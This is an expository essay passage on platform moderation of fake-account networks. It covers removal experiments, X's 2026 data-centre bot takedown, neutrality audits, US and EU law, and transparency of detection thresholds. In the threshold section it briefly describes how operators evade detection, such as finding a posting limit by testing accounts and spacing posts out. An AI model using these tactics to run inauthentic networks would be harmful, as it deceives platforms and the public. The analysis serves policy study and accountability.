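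These results show that some operations were well placed to spread a message, but not how much influence they had. The simulated audience also includes the operation's own accounts, which made up 37% of the network in the United Arab Emirates case. Neither method estimates what would have happened if a platform had removed the accounts. Some people who retweeted from them might have found the same post through somebody else.

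### An experiment on inorganic amplification

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed inorganic amplification and left everything else in place. A platform could run one, starting with networks it had identified from login records or payments. If it chose accounts because their claims were false, it would be testing fact-checking again, and if it chose them only because they acted alike, it might remove genuine campaigners.

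The platform would then divide users at random into three groups. The first would see the service unchanged. For the second, the platform would leave the fake accounts' posts in place but stop their likes and shares from affecting popularity counts or ranking. For the third, it would hide the accounts and everything they had posted, including copies that genuine users had reshared. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of false popularity, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the posts themselves.

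The platform should randomly assign whole communities whose members mostly interact with each other, rather than individuals, and it would need many such communities. If it assigned individuals, a person in the third group might still hear the network's claims from a friend in the first, which would make removal seem less effective than it was.

Leaving known manipulators in place for research is hard to justify, especially if they are harassing or defrauding people. The platform should remove those accounts immediately. It could study the rest during the days it already spends confirming that a network is fake, by hiding the suspected accounts from some communities earlier than from others.

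Measuring belief would be the most difficult part, because the average effect is probably tiny. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

If removing a network changed an opinion by 0.05 standard deviations in everyone, an experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect the change. If only 15% of people would have seen the network's posts, as on Facebook in 2020, and nobody else was affected, the average effect would fall to 0.0075 standard deviations and each group would need about 279,000 people. Assigning whole communities instead of individuals would raise the number further. Appel and colleagues suggest recruiting people who are likely to see such networks, which would reduce the number, or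 following people for longer.

Other outcomes would be easier to measure because platforms already record them for all users, so no survey is needed. Platforms know who saw a post, who reported abuse and whose posts gained visibility after the fake ones disappeared. They should also count how many genuine accounts they removed by mistake and how soon the operators of fake accounts returned. An experiment could therefore establish whether removal reduces exposure and harassment long before it could detect a change in opinions.

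## Neutrality, law and accountability

The last of the five premises is that rules about behaviour are more neutral than rulings on truth and make platforms easier to hold to account. This matters even if fake accounts change few opinions, because a platform that polices political speech needs a justification that people on all sides can accept.

The argument for moderating by behaviour is that a platform can remove 300 accounts because one office runs them all under invented names, without the company or any official having to decide whether the accounts were right about vaccines or tariffs. The same rule covers the left and the right, and governments as well as their opponents. François and douek describe how Facebook applied its rule to a Western ally, acting against a network run by people associated with the French military that targeted audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic.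 Fact-checkers can also hold everyone to one standard, but they have to reach a new verdict on every claim, and people who dislike the verdict often see bias in it.

A rule can be neutral in its wording but not in its enforcement or effects. The wording is neutral if it doesn't single out any opinion. Enforcement is neutral if the platform chooses which networks to investigate without regard to their politics. The effects are neutral if genuine users on different sides run about the same risk of a wrongful penalty. Equal numbers of removals wouldn't show this, since one side may run more fake accounts than the other.

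### Who gets investigated

Suppose two parties each run ten networks of fake accounts, and a platform investigates eight of the first party's networks and two of the second's. Every removal would be correct under a neutrally worded rule, but enforcement would favour the second party.

Platforms often decide where to look for violations in response to outside pressure or tips. In 2020, after months of public criticism, several of them acted against the QAnon conspiracy movement. François and douek note that Twitter justified its removals by the accounts' behaviour, Facebook by who the actors were, and YouTube by the content. Twitter's rule was behavioural, but QAnon had become notorious for its followers' beliefs, and those beliefs were a large part of the reason Twitter applied the rule to them.

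Governments also supply tips to platforms. Politico revealed that the French government had emailed Facebook evidence of a Russian campaign in Africa, where people associated with the French military were running their own campaign. Platforms' reports on government requests typically cover only legal orders, so they leave out informal tips that the platforms act on. François and douek also cite reporting that geography and public relations influence which campaigns platforms pursue.

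### X and the data-centre accounts

Content can also determine which removals a company publicises. On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in one bot farm. In the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X said that 200 of the accounts were posting in ways that might distort what it called a "legitimate debate" over AI and energy in the United States. Some of the posts claimed that AI data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid. Others were cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

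X didn't call any of these claims false, and it cited its authenticity rule rather than a misinformation rule. To that extent, the announcement is a good example of truth-agnostic moderation. But the 200 accounts made up only 0.1% of the farm, and X singled them out by the subject of their posts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the other accounts were doing. X said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rule, but didn't say how many of the 200,000 it had suspended.

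Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts in an archive of suspended accounts. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, he searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. His search may have missed some of the 200 accounts, but X seems to have acted quickly against those he found. X publicised the suspensions seven months later, when data centres had become a major political dispute.

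Elon Musk owns X, and his AI businesses depend on data centres. X did not respond to a request for comment, according to the news site Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. That interest doesn't make X's finding false. In June, OpenAI had described what Linvill considers the same campaign, although OpenAI has a similar interest.

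The publicity may have affected people who had nothing to do with the accounts. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. The day after X's announcement, an interviewer asked the governor of Texas whether China was driving concerns about data centres, and he replied that he had restricted construction because of what his constituents had told him. Announcing that fake accounts supported a cause can cast suspicion on its genuine supporters, even if hardly anyone saw the fake accounts. X could have reduced this risk by publishing a breakdown of what all 200,000 accounts posted about and how many people saw them.

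### Effects that metadata can't show

Friction and detection can affect political groups unequally without anyone intending it. Twitter's extra step before a retweet hurt left-wing news outlets more than right-wing ones, and detectors tested on Telegram wrongly flagged channels in some political groups far more often than those in others.

*Spiral of Silence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a platform that removes toxic posts after users flag them. Even if the platform targets only toxicity, the removals can put an ideological minority at a disadvantage, because users may flag posts that are merely unpopular with the majority. The model is about posts, but a platform that investigated accounts in response to user reports could have the same problem. The paper recommends that platforms audit their decisions for fairness across groups as well as for accuracy.

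A strictly content-agnostic platform can't carry out that audit, because it doesn't know anyone's politics. *Content-Agnostic Moderation for Stance-Neutral Recommendations* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2024) examines the closely related question of whether a moderator can balance the political stances in people's recommendations using only records such as clicks and how many times each article appeared.

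There is a proof that no method can guarantee a balanced selection of articles from click records alone. Suppose a site has four articles, two for a new nuclear plant and two against, and a moderator who can't read them wants to show readers one from each side. Whichever two the moderator chooses, readers could have produced exactly the same click records if those two had taken the same side. No calculation based only on the records can therefore rule out an unbalanced pair.

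A method may still work in practice if clicks happen to reveal stances. Li and colleagues tested several methods in a simulation with 100 users and 3,000 articles, each leaning left, centre or right. They scored how far the recommended articles departed from an even split, which would score 0.

| Method | Equal numbers of left, centre and right articles | 80% left-wing articles |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.201 | 0.255 |
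| Equal exposure for every article | 0.109 | 0.364 |
| Dispersing clusters | 0.126 | 0.188 |

Giving every article equal exposure can favour one side, even though the rule seems neutral. When 80% of the articles were left-wing, it made the imbalance worse because it reproduced the bias in the supply. An operator who floods a site with articles would benefit from such a rule.

The dispersal method finds groups of users who keep getting the same articles, then replaces some of their recommendations with articles from other groups. It improved the balance in both cases, but clicks fell by 10% to 12%. It works because people with similar politics tend to get similar articles, so the software can use the groups as a substitute for stances. When the simulated site recommended articles at random, the groups no longer reflected users' politics, and dispersal made practically no difference when 80%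 of the articles were left-wing.

Li and colleagues studied recommendations, but the reasoning in their proof also applies to auditing the removal of fake accounts. Two sets of removed accounts could have identical posting times and sharing patterns, yet one could be spread evenly across the parties while the other came almost entirely from one party. A platform that never reads posts can promise that its rules are worded neutrally, but someone has to look at what the removed accounts posted to find out whether the rules' effects are neutral.

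### American law

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. A platform can legally remove a post because of its content, so it doesn't need behavioural rules to comply with the Constitution. The difference between content and behaviour matters when a legislature regulates platforms.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, so the government must show a compelling interest and a law closely tailored to it. A content-neutral law usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and allows a less closely tailored law. The legal scholars Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch argued in 2023 that governments could therefore require platforms to add friction. They compare such requirements to traditional rules about the time, place and manner of speech. A city may limit the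 volume of loudspeakers at night whatever the speakers are saying, and by the same reasoning a legislature might require a pause before someone forwards a message to hundreds of people.

American courts give much more weight to a law's wording and purpose than to its effects. In a 1989 case about concert volume in New York's Central Park, the Supreme Court held that a rule can be neutral even if it happens to burden some speakers more than others. So if a law required something like Twitter's extra step, the unequal losses of left-wing and right-wing outlets would not be enough to make it content-based.

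Such a law would also have to respect the platforms' rights, which the Supreme Court considered in July 2024 in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited content moderation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Texas law, HB 20, prohibits platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from "censoring" people because of their viewpoint. Under the law, censoring includes removing a post, making it less visible or reducing its author's income.

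A rule against fake accounts would be easier to defend under HB 20 than a rule against false claims, since a platform can enforce it without considering anyone's viewpoint. But a banned user could still argue that the company had investigated their network because of the network's politics. Neutral wording in the rule wouldn't be enough to answer that complaint, and the company would need evidence of how it chooses which networks to investigate.

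The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices that the First Amendment protects when they apply their own standards to decide what their main feeds show. A lower court had reasoned that HB 20 was viewpoint-neutral and would survive intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a state has no valid interest in changing the balance of opinions on private platforms. A legislature that wanted to require friction would therefore need another purpose, such as preventing deception by fake accounts, and there is hardly any evidence that friction does this.

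*Moody* may protect moderation by content more strongly than moderation by behaviour. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the majority left open whether algorithms that don't express anything deserve the same protection. A company that removes hate speech is expressing a view about what belongs on its service. A company that acted only on timestamps might find it harder to argue that it was expressing a view, which could leave states freer to regulate it. It could reply that keeping deceptive accounts out is also a choice about what kind of community to have, but the Court didn't settle this.

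HB 20 also requires platforms to notify users when they remove a post and to explain why, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The courts of appeals disagreed about such duties. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* records that the court in the Florida case thought explaining "millions of [decisions] per day" would be "unduly burdensome" and would discourage platforms from moderating, but the court in the Texas case was not persuaded.

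The industry groups that challenged Texas's HB 20 are still asking for a ruling that the whole law is invalid. One of them, CCIA (2025), argues in a revised complaint that the applications the Supreme Court criticised are the law's main ones. The case was still open at the end of November 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*).

### The Digital Services Act

European Union law gives users more rights against a platform. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce any risks their services create to elections, public debate or fundamental rights. They have to consider how people might manipulate the service through inauthentic use or automation. The Act doesn't define a fake account or require platforms to remove every one, so each company still writes its own rules on them.

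The Act also requires a platform to give users reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account. The explanation must give the facts behind the decision, the rule involved, whether software played a part and how to challenge the outcome. Users of all but the smallest platforms then have at least six months to complain to the company, which can't decide complaints by software alone. They can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding, or to court.

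The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to give reasons for restricting "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which its preamble describes as material spread by manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts. This exception makes sense for a spammer with 10,000 accounts, who doesn't need a separate explanation for each one. But it covers only commercial material, so a political network should still receive reasons. To apply the exception, a platform has to decide that the material is commercial and deceptive, which it can't do from posting times.

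Users would struggle to correct a mistaken use of the exception. The exception doesn't apply to the right to complain, but a small business that a platform has mistaken for a spammer may not learn enough to write a useful complaint. It may not even discover that the platform is showing its posts to fewer people.

The Act's exemption for spam from bots and fake accounts suggests that purely behavioural bans can require reasons. A company might argue that they don't, because the Act requires reasons when a platform acts because the information a user provided was illegal or broke its rules, whereas a ban for suspicious timing concerns how the user acted. But lawmakers would hardly have needed the exemption if bans for inauthentic use had never required reasons.

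The European Commission has enforced several of these duties. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over Romania's annulled presidential election, partly to examine how the company had dealt with coordinated inauthentic manipulation. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain themselves or supply evidence when they appealed. Meta denied breaking the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" tick without a meaningful identity check, which made it harder for people to judge whether an account was authentic. The Commission also found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

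The findings against Meta and X concerned appeals, labels and access to data. They didn't settle how much similarity between accounts justifies a ban, or how many genuine users a platform may remove by mistake.

### Should platforms publish their thresholds?

Moderation by behaviour is in one respect harder to hold to account than fact-checking. When fact-checkers rate a post false, they publish an article with their reasons. The post's author can respond with a better source, and anyone else can judge who is right. But someone accused of coordination has to show that they are not working with hundreds of strangers, and only the platform holds the evidence they would need.

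To appeal effectively, users need to know what behaviour the platform objected to. A trade unionist who learns only that a platform judged her account "inauthentic" can do little except deny it. But if the platform tells her that she posted the same text as 40 other accounts on Tuesday evening, she can show that the union emailed the text to its members that afternoon.

The same details would help a manipulator. An operator who learns that the platform looks for identical posts within 60 seconds can tell the accounts to wait two minutes and change a few words. In the Telegram experiment, spreading posts over six hours defeated the timing detector. The people behind the data-centre campaign used ChatGPT to write work reports that discussed how platforms detect accounts, and OpenAI found that they aimed to avoid losing their accounts by anticipating enforcement. When Reddit disclosed Russian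 activity in 2018, it said it had shared little beforehand because it didn't want to "tip our hand too much" during an investigation.

However, manipulators can discover a simple threshold by testing it, even if the platform keeps it secret. Suppose a platform suspends any account that posts more than a set number of times a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. An operator can try 500 posts with one account, then 250 or 750 with the next depending on the result, and find the limit with about ten accounts. At the average price of a registration code for X, these would cost about a dollar. A platform can make this harder by delaying suspensions, varying the limit or combining several signals. But an honest user usually has only one account and can't risk losing it by experimenting, so a secret limit can leave her knowing less about the rules than a professional manipulator does.

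Disclosing a signal does more damage when the signal is easy to evade. People running several accounts can easily change when they post, so publishing an exact time limit could make it useless. To keep their accounts from being linked by shared devices and internet connections, they have to buy more of both. A platform can therefore often safely tell users that it linked their accounts through a shared device, as long as it doesn't reveal private information about other people.

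An outside reviewer could also rule on appeals after examining the full file in confidence, including evidence that the platform doesn't show the user. The user would still learn which rule the platform had applied and could submit evidence. Meta has already given the Oversight Board some of its figures on Community Notes in confidence. The weakness of this arrangement is that users would have to trust a reviewer whose decisions they can't check.

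A platform could publish other information that would give manipulators little help, such as thresholds it no longer uses. It could also publish how many people appealed against each rule and how many succeeded, broken down by country and language. These figures wouldn't help the trade unionist with her own appeal, but they could show that the rule used against her often catches the wrong people.

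### Penalties that users can't see

Reducing the reach of a suspicious account is a milder penalty than removing it, but it is harder to challenge. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how platforms reduce the reach of posts they disapprove of by leaving them out of recommendations completely, ranking them lower or keeping them from certain users. Authors can see that a post has been deleted, but they may not notice reduced reach because the post stays up and just seems unpopular.

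Gillespie found that companies didn't include these reductions in their transparency reports. Much of the evidence about the reductions came from surveys of users who suspected that a platform was hiding their posts. Some of those users were probably wrong, but they had no good way to find out.

Even a company that wants to be open would find it difficult to measure how much of a user's audience is lost when it lowers their ranking. A post's audience tomorrow depends partly on who shares it today, so nobody knows how many people would otherwise have seen it. A platform could still tell users that it had lowered their ranking, when, and under which rule. European law now requires platforms to disclose most of this, except in cases of commercial spam.

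YouTube says that recommending a video less preserves free speech because people can still find it. Facebook has published a fairly detailed list of the kinds of content it demotes. In private conversations, people told Gillespie that reducing reach is less politically risky than removal, because conservative politicians and commentators complain loudly when a platform deletes their posts. If that is a common motive, companies may reduce reach partly because fewer people will object to a penalty they can't see.

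Platforms often prefer milder penalties when their evidence of manipulation is uncertain, so genuine users whom a detector flags by mistake are especially likely to receive them.

### What takedown reports leave out

Since 2017, platforms have published more about covert political campaigns than about most other kinds of moderation, but François and douek argue that these reports give a distorted picture. A company that classifies a network as an influence operation is expected to describe it, sometimes with examples and data, whereas one that classifies the same network as spam only adds the accounts to a large total.

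Labelling a removal as spam can conceal a decision about political content. On the day of the 2020 American election, YouTube removed popular videos that showed invented results. It had no rule at the time against false claims of victory, so it removed them as spam and gave no further explanation. Its records therefore listed a decision about some of the most sensitive political content of the year as routine spam enforcement.

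Companies can also have reasons to report more operations, since a long list of removals makes a platform look vigilant. A rising total may reflect more manipulation, better detection or a broader definition of manipulation. Some manipulators also want the publicity. Before the 2018 midterm elections, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency published a manifesto boasting that it controlled American votes, apparently hoping people would lose faith in the election.

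A company can draw more criticism by disclosing its actions than by staying silent. After Facebook and Twitter acted against the accounts linked to Turning Point Action, critics asked why they hadn't done so sooner. Google didn't disclose whether it had investigated, and escaped similar criticism. In October 2020, Facebook published what it called the first in a series of reports on less clear-cut inauthentic behaviour, but a year later it hadn't published a second.

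Platforms used to share data about the accounts they had removed, which let independent researchers correct some of these distortions. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that the observatory published more than 70 analyses of removals and covert operations between 2019 and 2024. They covered networks linked to Russia, China and Iran, but also one run by contractors connected to the Pentagon. The platforms could see login records and devices, while the researchers could follow an operation from one platform to another. The researchers' evidence supported the company's conclusion about who was responsible in some cases but not others.

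Much of this sharing has stopped. Twitter released its data on the six networks that had targeted the 2022 midterms the day before Musk bought the company. DiResta describes the August 2026 announcement as X's first public takedown in years, and X published screenshots instead of a data set. She attributes the decline to a political campaign that portrayed research on manipulation as censorship. She has a stake in this argument because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, one of the campaign's main targets.

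The dispute weakens the claim that behavioural rules are easier for everyone to accept. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, accused one of the department's former offices of "censorship-by-proxy" through the partnership during the 2020 election. DiResta replies that the office sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and did not ask in any of them for anyone to be censored. The partnership thought nine were worth passing to platforms, which made their own decisions. When X announced its findings about Chinese accounts, Rogers welcomed them as a shift towards exposing propaganda. DiResta answered that Stanford and the old Twitter had done the same for years. People evidently judge this kind of enforcement by who carries it out and whom it affects, as well as by how neutral the rule is.

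Independent checking now depends partly on luck. Linvill could test X's announcement because his university keeps data from suspended accounts and because one of X's screenshots happened to include an unusual hashtag. If X had cropped out the hashtag, he would have had much less to search for.
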